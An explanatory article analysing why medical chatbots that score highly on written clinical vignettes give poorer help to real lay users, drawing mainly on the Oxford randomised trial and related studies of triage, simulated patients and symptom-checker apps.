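# Why medical chatbots do worse with real people than on written test cases: model brittleness or failed interaction

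## The gap, its two explanations, and how an experiment could tell them apart

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, including medical writing. They now score highly on written tests of medical knowledge. People also ask them about their own health, and ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. But a model that scores highly on the tests can still give poor advice to the people who type those questions.

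The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public read a medical scenario, discussed it with a chatbot, and then named the likely condition and the right next step. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) recounts the case of a participant with a gallstones scenario who told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the same models, the models identified the condition about 95 percent of the time, while participants using them did so less than 35 percent of the time. Science News reports that the models alone chose the right next step 56 percent of the time, and participants 44 percent.

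The vignette-to-practice gap is this fall in performance when models go from answering written cases to helping real people or handling real records. One explanation is that the models' clinical competence is brittle and holds only for clean, complete inputs. The other is that the competence is real but is lost in the exchange between person and model. A developer who accepts the first explanation will work on the model's medical reasoning, while one who accepts the second will work on how the chatbot asks questions and explains its answers.

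### What a written case measures

A clinical vignette is a written patient case. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* describes vignettes as short, clear texts about realistic situations, which let many physicians assess the same patient. They are also cheap, and a researcher can give them to a model as easily as to a doctor.

Many of the vignettes that AI researchers use resemble questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to practise in the United States. In a sample question in USMLE's *Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 30-year-old man comes to an emergency department with renal colic. The text gives his history, urine results, an X-ray and an ultrasound scan showing a 4-millimetre stone. The candidate must choose the most appropriate next step, besides intravenous fluids, from five options. The correct answer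 is to strain the urine. Someone has already questioned and examined the man, ordered the scan and discarded irrelevant details.

Each question has one best answer, though other options may be partly right. USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* puts the usual passing mark at roughly 60 percent of questions correct. A model that "passes the licensing exam" has therefore picked the expected answer on at least about three in five questions, and its multiple-choice score doesn't measure how it handles a conversation. The exam once tested this separately in Step 2 Clinical Skills, where candidates saw actors playing patients. The exam's sponsors suspended that part in May 2020 and later dropped their plans to bring it back (USMLE, 2021).

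Naming a condition also differs from choosing a disposition, the recommended next step, which ranges from self-care to calling an ambulance. Choosing a disposition is called triage. A person can choose the right one without knowing the diagnosis. For example, a sudden headache with a stiff neck calls for emergency care whether the cause is meningitis or a bleed. A person can also name the condition correctly and choose the wrong disposition, because the same condition may need a hospital in one patient and a few days' rest in another. A scenario's writers know which condition they had in mind, but in the Oxford trial a panel of doctors judged which disposition was right. Errors in disposition also differ in severity, since sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time, while keeping a sick person at home may kill them. We therefore cannot infer the gap for dispositions from the gap for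 conditions, and in the Oxford figures the two differ greatly in size.

Doctors show a similar gap between what they know and what they do with patients, which health researchers call the "know-do gap". To measure it in rural Sichuan, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, first sent fieldworkers who announced themselves as mock patients with diabetes or angina. About a month later they sent trained actors with the same scripts, whom the clinicians took for real patients. Their "vignettes" were spoken, and the clinician had to ask for the facts, whereas below a vignette is a written case, usually a complete one. The parallel with chatbots is imperfect. In the know-do gap, one person both knows and acts, and may fail to act for lack of effort or incentive. With a chatbot, the model has the knowledge and the user acts,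 so information has to pass from the user to the model and back.

### The chain from symptom to action

That crossing has six steps.

1. What the person knows. People can usually tell where it hurts. They may have no idea that their blood pressure is low, or that a tablet they take every morning is relevant.
2. What the person says. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, assembled some 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. They point out that patients generally leave necessary details out of the first message, partly because they do not know which details matter.
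3. What the model asks. It may follow up on a vague complaint or answer at once.
4. What the model infers about the condition and the disposition from everything now in the conversation.
5. How the model words and ranks its advice. The right diagnosis might come fourth in a list of six. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a set of test conversations built from real patient questions, notes another failure of this kind: a correct answer in language so clinical that the patient cannot act on it.
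6. What the person takes from the advice, and then does.

Elicitation is getting the facts needed for a judgement, whether the person volunteers them (step 2) or the model asks for them (step 3). Uptake is whether the person notices, understands, believes and acts on the advice (step 6). A test in which the model receives a complete vignette and answers alone skips the first three steps and the last. It measures inference, and the wording of the answer only to the extent that the scoring considers it.

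A large gap need not have one large cause, because small failure rates at each step can compound. In an invented example, if each of the six steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 53 percent of the time.

Rebecca Payne, a general practitioner and the Oxford trial's lead medical practitioner, compares this with how doctors learn to run a consultation. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, she describes the Calgary–Cambridge model, which has long been used in medical teaching. Little of the model is diagnosis in the narrow sense. The parts she lists are building rapport, gathering information through careful questions, understanding the patient's concerns, explaining the findings, and agreeing on a plan.

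### Brittleness and interaction failure

A brittle model performs well on familiar, clean inputs but much worse when the input changes in ways a competent clinician would handle. The term comes from earlier research on rule-based "expert systems". Brittleness belongs at step 4. Training gives one reason to expect it. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patient–AI interaction at Mass General Brigham, told the *New York Times*, The Star's source, that models train mainly on medical textbooks and case reports and get far less experience of the free-form decisions through which doctors learn. In a case report, a clinician has already chosen the facts and put them in clinical language. A model might learn to match that language to diagnoses but do poorly when a frightened person writes three lines about a stomach ache. Its high vignette score would then overstate how well it handles real patients.

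The definition of brittleness must include the comparison with a competent clinician. If a message omits a decisive fact and no doctor could have done better with it, the model's wrong answer is not evidence of brittleness.

Interaction failure means that the model can produce the correct answer from the full facts, but the answer is lost in the exchange. It occurs at steps 2, 5 and 6. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford trial's senior author, says in Science News, "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." Payne also describes the problem as a failure of communication between human and machine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) more generally traces the gap to unstated assumptions about how people will use a model. A benchmark (a standard test set) may rest on the assumption that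 the user supplies everything in one message and then follows the model's advice.

An older distinction in cognitive science, between competence and performance, underlies the dispute. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while anxiety can make a knowledgeable student perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing capacity, when something outside that capacity may have interfered. A user's failure to mention where it hurts looks like one such outside factor.

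This supports the interaction explanation, though less than it may seem to, because the argument depends on what counts as ideal conditions. If they include a complete, well-written case, a high vignette score establishes competence by definition, and every later loss must have a cause other than the model. But nobody would call a doctor competent who could diagnose only from other doctors' notes. The example of the cheating student also applies here, since a model may choose the right letter by recognising a familiar type of exam question.

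Both explanations can be true at once, in shares that differ from model to model and from one kind of patient to another.

### Who should ask the questions?

Step 3 has not yet been assigned to either explanation, and much of the disagreement is about where it belongs. In the gallstones conversation, the user left out the location of the pain, and the chatbot did not get it by asking. That could be counted as a failure of the model's competence or of the interaction.

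*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests models on medical records and on patient interviews, treats interviewing as a model skill and describes patient communication as a "capability bottleneck". A good argument for this is that which question to ask depends on which diagnoses are still open. Someone who has not thought of gallstones, for example, has no reason to ask whether the pain is under the right ribs. On that view, a poor question is an early sign of poor diagnostic reasoning. Andrew Bean, the Oxford trial's lead author, also holds that users should not have to craft the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

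Alternatively, a model might be able to produce all the right questions when a user requests them, but still answer immediately when nobody does. Its medical knowledge would then be adequate, and the problem would be how it converses, which a developer could perhaps change with an instruction. Payne's account fits this reading because it treats careful questioning as part of communication.

An experiment could test part of this. Researchers could give a model an incomplete case, instruct it to ask questions before answering, and answer those questions truthfully. If it asks for the relevant missing information, its earlier failure to ask was a default behavior rather than an inability. If its questions miss that information, the weakness is in its clinical reasoning, not in the interaction. Without such a test, two people can agree on every observation and still disagree about the explanation,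 because one considers asking questions part of medicine and the other considers it part of conversation.

### Changing one part at a time

The natural way to separate the explanations is to change one part of the exchange (the user, the tool, the wording, the answer format or the reader) and hold the rest fixed. We can call this a "substitution test". Meng and colleagues ran something close to one when they kept the script and replaced the announced patient with an undercover one.

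An experiment can keep the model the same and replace the lay user with a doctor, a better-informed layperson, or a simulated patient (a second language model instructed to play the patient). A better result with a doctor could fit either explanation, because doctors pass on more of the relevant facts and also write in the clinical language that a brittle model needs. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to check whether the lay user's messages already contained the decisive facts.

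In one type of comparison, similar people work through the same scenario with different tools, such as a chatbot, a search engine or an app that asks questions. This comes closest to what a patient would want to know, but it is the hardest comparison to interpret because two tools usually differ in more than one way.

One test is to change the wording of a case while keeping its facts the same. This involves no conversation, so elicitation and uptake can't affect the result. The difficulty is keeping the facts the same. "It hurts when I breathe in" is a fair lay version of "pleuritic chest pain", but "my chest hurts" omits a fact that a doctor would use.

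One comparison keeps the facts the same but changes the answer format, so that the model chooses a letter in one version and writes freely in the other. The main worry is cueing, where a list of options reminds respondents of something they would not otherwise have thought of. Pham, Roy and colleagues (2009) tested this in human doctors in *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*. They gave 350 rheumatologists one vignette about a woman due to start a powerful arthritis drug, and randomly assigned each doctor to open questions, a checklist of only correct items, or a checklist that also included plausible wrong items. The format can also work against a model. Millière and Rathkopf warn that requiring a particular form of answer may add a demand unrelated to the ability under test, so a low score in a rigid format may be weak evidence about medical competence.

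One comparison keeps the advice the same but changes the reader, by having a second person read the finished conversation and report what it recommends. This isolates uptake almost completely, provided the new reader reports only what the text contains and doesn't supply the answer from medical training.

| Test | If the model is brittle | If the interaction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different user | Results depend on how closely the messages resemble clinical prose, even when the facts are equal | Results depend on how many of the needed facts the user passes on, and on how well the user reads the reply |
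| Same user, different tool | People improve only with a tool that reasons better from untidy input | People improve with a tool that asks more or explains more plainly, even if it knows no more medicine |
| Same facts, different wording | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Same facts, different answer format | The score falls once the cueing options are gone | The score hardly moves, since neither version involves a person |
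| Same advice, different reader | No reader finds the right answer, because the text does not contain it | A more careful or better-trained reader finds what the first one missed |

It is tempting to run several such tests and add up the losses. Raman and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Write R_B for performance on the benchmark and R_D for performance in deployment, that is, in real use. Then

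R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a,

where each Γ_a is the contribution of one assumption *a* that held in the benchmark and fails in use. Their assumptions concern who writes the query, whether the exchange has one turn or many, and who makes the final decision. They call the sum approximate, because the individual contributions depend on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. The gallstones case makes it easy to see why. An omitted detail is fatal if the model has to answer after one message and may cost nothing if it can ask a question, so the price of the omission depends on whether follow-up is already part of the test. Nor do these assumptions line up with the two explanations. A model may do worse on patients' own messages because facts are missing, or because the facts are all there in unfamiliar words.

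Subtracting the score for a person with a model from the score for the model alone can mislead, because the two scores may measure different tasks. If a researcher credits the model when the right condition appears anywhere in its reply, but credits the person only for naming it in a final answer, part of the difference comes from the marking. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) addressed this problem outside medicine in *ChatBench*. They put the same 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to models alone and to people working with those models. They tested the models alone with both single-letter answers and free text, which is closer to what a chatbot user sees. They also recorded how people did with no model. That comparison is needed because people have their own beliefs and can reject good advice or catch a mistake in bad advice, so the pair can score higher or lower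 than the model alone. A researcher with the transcripts can also check whether the right answer appeared in the conversation before the person gave a different one.

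## The Oxford trial of 1,298 members of the public

The gallstones conversation comes from a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues compared three groups, each using a different chatbot, with a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the same scenarios to the chatbots with no person involved, and counted how often a correct condition came up during the conversations. We can use these measurements to see roughly where the correct answer is lost between the model and the user.

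### Ten scenarios and four groups

The researchers drafted their scenarios from clinical summaries by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service in England. They chose ten common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without medical vocabulary. The most dangerous were subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The others were pneumonia, gallstones, renal colic, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis and the common cold. Each scenario described the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and deliberately included unnecessary details. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night.

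Participants answered two questions about each scenario. One asked which healthcare service they needed, with five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, the emergency department, or an ambulance. The other asked them to explain their choice and name every condition they considered relevant.

Seven doctors, with an average of 24 years' experience, supplied the reference answers. Three of them revised each scenario until they all agreed on one disposition, meaning which of five services the patient should use. The other four, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists. The marking was much more lenient for conditions than for dispositions. Participants were marked correct if they named any condition on the merged list, but they had to choose the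 exact service and got no credit for a neighbouring one.

Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or the control group. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the trial continued until every group had given 600 responses. The chatbot users did not know which model they were using. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

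An obvious objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told the *New York Times* that people may talk differently about a made-up scenario than about their own health. This could make the task harder or easier. Participants asked about a pain could only reread the text, whereas a real patient would feel it, but the text gave them every fact that the doctors thought relevant, which no real patient has. Embarrassment may also matter. Some patients lie because they are ashamed, as VentureBeat's *Just add humans* points out, but participants had no reason to be ashamed of a fictional student's headache. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk. They accept that this removed the urgency and stress of real symptoms, and they recommend more realistic tests only after models succeed with written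 scenarios.

### Chatbot users against the control group

The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition (odds ratio 1.76, 95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) and to name the conditions that doctors had flagged as dangerous. The groups did not differ significantly on dispositions. People in the GPT-4o group were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

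People diagnosed better with a search engine than with a chatbot, even though a search engine does no diagnosing. One possible reason is that they did not have to describe the full case to the search engine. Someone reading the NHS page on gallstones can compare it with every detail of the scenario. A chatbot user has to give the model those details first, and the model can't take account of any they leave out. The trial did not test this explanation, but it fits an interaction failure better than a brittle model.

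The choice of conditions may have helped the control group. Many people have heard of gallstones and pneumonia, and can remember them or recognise them on a web page. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual presentations. A model's wide knowledge could be more useful in those cases because users would not know what to search for, but they would also have less idea which symptoms to mention. We can't tell which effect is larger from ten scenarios about common conditions.

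Low pay is a weaker objection to this comparison than it first appears, because the control group earned the same. It may well have widened the gap between people and models alone, since someone who earns £2.25 has little reason to type out a long medical history.

### Where the correct condition disappears

To test the models alone, Bean and colleagues gave each one the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the questions the participants had to answer. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average, while participants did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases in every chatbot group. The share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition at some point fell between these two figures. The researchers measured this share by having GPT-4o extract the names of conditions from the models' replies.

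| Relevant condition identified | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Points lost before or during the model's replies | 29.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
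| Points lost after the model's replies | over 31.2 | over 32.5 | over 38.7 | over 34.1 |

On average, the success rate falls by about 26 points before the model mentions a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more between that mention and the participant's answer. At most about half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition ended with the participant naming one. The true share may be lower, because some participants probably named a condition they already knew and the model never mentioned. The differences between the three models deserve less attention, because Bean and colleagues give margins of about six points either way for the conversation figures. Command R+ may not have done better than the others.

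This breakdown is weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group. The researchers preregistered the human experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data, but added the tests of models alone afterwards to explain its result. A gap of 60 points is too big to blame on choices made after the fact, but its exact size depends on them, especially on how the researchers marked lists. A list was marked correct if it had one match, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for all relevant conditions can easily list more, and limiting it to one or two would probably have lowered its score and narrowed the gap.

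### The loss before the model names the condition

The 26-point drop could have several causes. Users may have left out necessary facts. The models may have failed to ask for them, or may have had the facts and drawn the wrong conclusion. Some users may also never have asked what was wrong with them. If a user asks only whether to see a GP, a model can give a sensible reply that names no condition, whereas the researchers explicitly asked for conditions when they tested the models without users. Only a wrong conclusion from adequate facts would be brittleness.

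Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The model therefore never received the missing facts in 9 conversations, and had the necessary information in at most 21.

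A rough calculation suggests that missing facts could account for nearly all of the loss at this stage. If the models had named a relevant condition in 95 percent of the conversations with enough information, and in none of the others, they would have succeeded in at most 66 percent of conversations, which is close to the 69 percent in the table. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because thirty conversations are a small sample and a model can often name a condition from the doctors' merged lists with incomplete information. If the models did so in some of the 9 incomplete conversations, they must have failed in more of the complete ones than the 5 percent assumed here.

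The *New York Times* reports that about half the time, mistakes appeared to result from user error. That figure probably comes from the 16 conversations, but there the researchers counted incomplete first messages. People also tell doctors their symptoms bit by bit, and nobody calls that an error, because the doctor asks for the rest.

The models seldom asked targeted questions. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated twelve of the trial's conversations using a scheme designed to assess how medical school applicants deal with patients. Three of the trial's authors also worked on this study. The experts rated the models as polite but poor at "structuring", which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. The twelve were the longest conversations for two of the scenarios, so they are not typical, but their length gave the models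 plenty of opportunity to ask.

One conversation begins with a user who has "a pain in my tummy". The model asked whether she had eaten something that disagreed with her or had felt stressed. In the reply that Amelung and colleagues print, she said the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals, which fits gallstones well. The model suggested that she might have eaten too much or too quickly, and recommended smaller meals and a walk. Her answer was useful, but the model never asked where the pain was. The problem here looks like clinical reasoning, because that question would have been an obvious one if the model had considered gallstones.

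### Errors the models made with the facts in front of them

Some of the 30 conversations went wrong for reasons that had little to do with missing information. In two of them, the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused its answer on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK. If an extra detail can lead a model away from a correct answer, getting users to say more will not always help.

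In the most widely reported example, two people given the haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It sent one to emergency care and suggested to the other that they might have a migraine and should rest in a dark room. *Science News* notes that this advice could kill a patient with a bleed. Bean told the *New York Times* that "very, very small words make very big differences".

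The two messages differed in a decisive fact as well as in wording. Only the person who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is what makes a doctor think of a bleed. The other message should still have been enough. The same symptoms can also mean meningitis, and a competent doctor would have asked how the headache started or sent the person to hospital anyway. The migraine answer is therefore an example of brittleness as defined earlier.

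It is unclear how common such instances are. A chatbot's replies to the same message vary between runs, so GPT-4o might have given better advice on a second run of the migraine user's message. Someone would have to send both messages many times to separate the effect of the wording from chance. Mahdi told Science News that the reason for the different answers is unknown.

Users also interacted with the models in different ways. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. In a conversation about renal colic, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to the correct conclusion.

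### Who is to blame for a poor choice from a mixed list?

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7 percent were on the lists. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34 percent, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

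The correct condition was often on the screen, but the user did not accept it. Science News reports that participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Two users in the 30 conversations seem to have judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A doctor reading the same conversations would presumably have picked out the relevant condition more often.

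But a user who could reliably pick out the correct third of the suggestions would hardly need the chatbot. Doctors also consider several possible conditions, and are honest to say so when information is incomplete. A good doctor then explains which is most likely and what would distinguish them. Amelung and colleagues found that the models often left this work to the user. In one conversation, a new mother described exhaustion and breathlessness, and the model first suggested angina or a heart attack. After she added that she had almost fainted and looked pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, and advised her to see a doctor to find out which. Anaemia fits her symptoms best. The trial would count a reply like this as a success for the model and, if she had then written "dehydration", would count the failure as the user's.

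It seems fairer to attribute most of this loss to the model than to the user. The model explained and ranked conditions poorly, which Bean and colleagues also treat as a problem for developers to fix. It is harder to tell whether the model also lacked medical competence. A model may rank conditions badly because it expresses itself badly or because it doesn't know which is most likely, and a score that requires only one match anywhere in the list can't distinguish the two. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations, so other researchers could show them to doctors and new lay readers and compare what each group concludes. If doctors also picked the wrong conditions, the fault would lie in the text.

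### Dispositions: weak before anyone joined in

The same breakdown gives a very different result for the choice of healthcare service. Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7 percent of the time, Command R+ 55.5 percent and Llama 3 48.8 percent, an average of 56.3 percent. Across the trial, participants chose correctly in 43.0 percent of their responses. The models alone therefore fell about 44 points short of a perfect score, and accuracy was about 13 points lower still when a person was involved. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. For conditions, the corresponding losses were 5 points for the models alone and at least 60 more when a person was involved.

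The simplest description of most of the failure on dispositions is that the models were not very good at triage. They did badly on clean, complete inputs with no user involved, so interaction can't be the cause, and brittleness isn't clearly the cause either. Calling it brittleness because the skill broke down when the task moved from familiar exam questions to a five-point scale of British health services stretches the term, since licensing questions rarely ask whether a person at home should call an ambulance.

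Part of the contrast comes from the strict marking. A model that chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance scored the same as one that advised self-care. Random guessing would have scored 20 percent. The trial didn't test doctors who were new to the scenarios, so we don't know how far below 100 percent a competent GP would have scored. A high score is plausible, because the three doctors who set the answers had rewritten the scenarios until they agreed.

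The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their number. In all four groups, participants tended to choose a less urgent service than the doctors had. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent services than the control group, but the difference was not significant. Bean and colleagues had also considered whether cautious chatbots would send too many people to hospital, and found little sign of it.

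The researchers counted only the conditions the models mentioned, not the dispositions, so nobody can yet say how many of the 13 points lost with a person involved were lost before the model gave its advice and how many after. Amelung and colleagues' transcripts show that the right disposition was sometimes missing from the conversation. One user told a model about months of abdominal pain and recent vomiting, and the model called the vomiting "a cause for concern". When the user asked how urgent this was and whether it needed attention that day, the model replied that it could find no relevant information. The user asked again and got much the same reply. The user had asked the right question, so the fault was clearly the model's.

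### Replacing the participants with a language model

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the participant. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and the two questions, and instructed it to use simple language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

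These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3 percent, compared with under 34.5 percent and about 43 percent for real participants. The simulated users did as well on dispositions as the models alone, so a conversation need not reduce accuracy if the user reports the case adequately and follows the advice. This supports the view that the 13 points lost with real participants came from the interaction.

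The result for conditions is harder to blame on the public. Even with a simulated user, who does not get bored or skim a long reply, the score was 34 points lower than that of the models alone, roughly half of the loss with real people. The exchange itself seems to cause much of the loss, for example through short messages in lay language or models that answer before they have asked enough.

However, replacing people with simulated users changes which facts the model receives, how they are worded, and how its reply is interpreted. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when told to act as if it had none, and on its own it identified a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of cases. Some of its correct answers may therefore have come from its own knowledge rather than from the model it consulted. We also can't tell whether it did better than people because it described the case more fully or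 because it chose better from the suggestions.

The simulated users also failed in different places from real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did, whereas real participants given the same scenario disagreed with each other. The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated users were easy for people. For dispositions with GPT-4o, real users scored only about 3 points higher where simulated users scored 10 points higher (regression coefficient 0.33 ± 0.25). The coefficients for the other two models were similar or smaller, and their margins included or reached zero. For conditions, all three coefficients were close to zero or slightly negative. Each estimate rests on just ten scenarios, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship, but there is no sign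 of a strong one. Benchmarks that use only simulated patients have the same problem.

Exam questions did not predict the results any better. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60 percent. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores for conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for dispositions in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. Exam scores and user scores were largely unrelated across scenarios.

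This comparison weakens the case for using exam scores to predict how models perform with real users, but it does not help to choose between the two explanations. We would expect the same result whether the models had only learned to recognise exam questions or had sound knowledge that never reached the user. Some topics also had few questions, with only 6 on tinnitus and 10 on subarachnoid haemorrhage.

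### Replies to the trial

An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which the company has since phased out. The spokesperson cited internal data in which many newer models made far fewer of the common types of mistake, including errors in potentially urgent situations. According to the same source, current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta did not comment.

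Bean and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that newer or specialised models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would only widen. Mahdi went further, telling Science News that the models were already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve. He has a good case when it comes to identifying conditions, where the models alone already scored 95 percent. More knowledge could add at most 5 points by that measure, while the score fell by over 60 points when members of the public used the models.

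His argument fails for dispositions, because the models alone had plenty of room to improve. Here we can compare OpenAI's claim with outside evidence, at least up to early 2026. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although those trained to reason at length before answering had improved at recognising cases fit for self-care. Choosing among three options is easier than choosing among the Oxford trial's five, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable. The lack of a trend is still evidence against the assumption that triage improves automatically with each new model,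 though the study does not cover models released since.

No journal seems to have published a critical letter about the trial or an independent reanalysis of it so far. The formal follow-up, *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, April 2026), fixed mislabelled axes on one figure and did not change any results.

The increase in follow-up questions is the part of OpenAI's reply most relevant to what went wrong. More questions could recover some of the 26 points lost before the models named a relevant condition. The number recovered would depend on what the models ask and how often the old one asked anything, since a sixfold increase from a very low rate might still be a low rate. The 34 points lost afterwards are a different problem, because the model had already named a relevant condition and the user needed a reason to prefer it to the others on the list.

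## Lay users given a question-asking app, a search engine or a newer chatbot

Participants in the Oxford trial had to decide what to tell the chatbot and then choose among its suggestions. A symptom-assessment app, also called a symptom checker, makes both tasks easier. If people choose the right care more often with an app than with a chatbot that gives equally accurate advice when tested without users, something in their exchange with the chatbot must be causing some of their mistakes. Researchers have also compared chatbots with search engines, and an ordinary chatbot with one modified to ask more questions.

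### How a symptom-assessment app works

The developers of a question-asking app write its questions in advance. The user enters a main complaint and then answers one question at a time, usually by tapping an option, and each answer helps determine the next question. The app then recommends a level of care, often with a list of possible conditions. Infermedica, which sells this technology, gives the same outline in *How governments are using AI to manage patient demand*, with a short series of questions followed by a care setting such as self-care.

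The app asks a woman with gallstones where it hurts, so she doesn't have to know that the location of her pain matters or rely on a language model to ask about it. It then gives her one recommendation, so she doesn't have to find it in several paragraphs of text. She still has to know the answers to the questions and believe the result. If none of the options describes her pain, she has to pick the closest one, whereas a chatbot would let her use her own words.

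A chatbot's advice can be much harder to find. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, includes a reply to someone who is dizzy. The right next step was to ask a specific question, but the chatbot asked it only at the end, after other medical content, where a dizzy reader might not reach it.

### Ada and ChatGPT in a randomised trial

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared a chatbot, ChatGPT, with a question-asking app, Ada, in a randomised trial. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany, none of them medical professionals, and gave each one a written case. The participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, and chose again. The task took about four minutes.

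All 27 cases came from online posts by real people asking whether they needed care. The percentages of correct decisions were as follows.

| Type of case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Emergency | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| See a doctor | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

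Overall accuracy rose by 11 points with Ada and did not change with ChatGPT. The difference between the tools was statistically significant, as were both changes on self-care cases. Neither change on emergency cases was significant, though both look large. Only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

Going by the percentages, about 34 more people were right after seeing Ada's advice than before, 29 of them on self-care cases. ChatGPT's average stayed flat because about ten fewer people were right on self-care cases and about eight more were right on the others. Its advice therefore did influence people, mostly towards more urgent care, whether or not the case needed it. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 13 percent of people raised their level of urgency and 4 percent lowered it. With Ada, 11 percent raised it and 16 percent lowered it.

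The participants never answered any questions themselves, so this result does not prove that asking questions helps. Three members of the research team separately entered each case into Ada, and participants saw the result that the majority obtained. ChatGPT received the full text of the case with a standard request for advice. Kopka and colleagues chose this design so that differences in how people enter symptoms would not affect the comparison. As a result, the trial left out the part of the exchange in which an app should help most. It compared the advice, the way each tool presented it, and what participants did with it.

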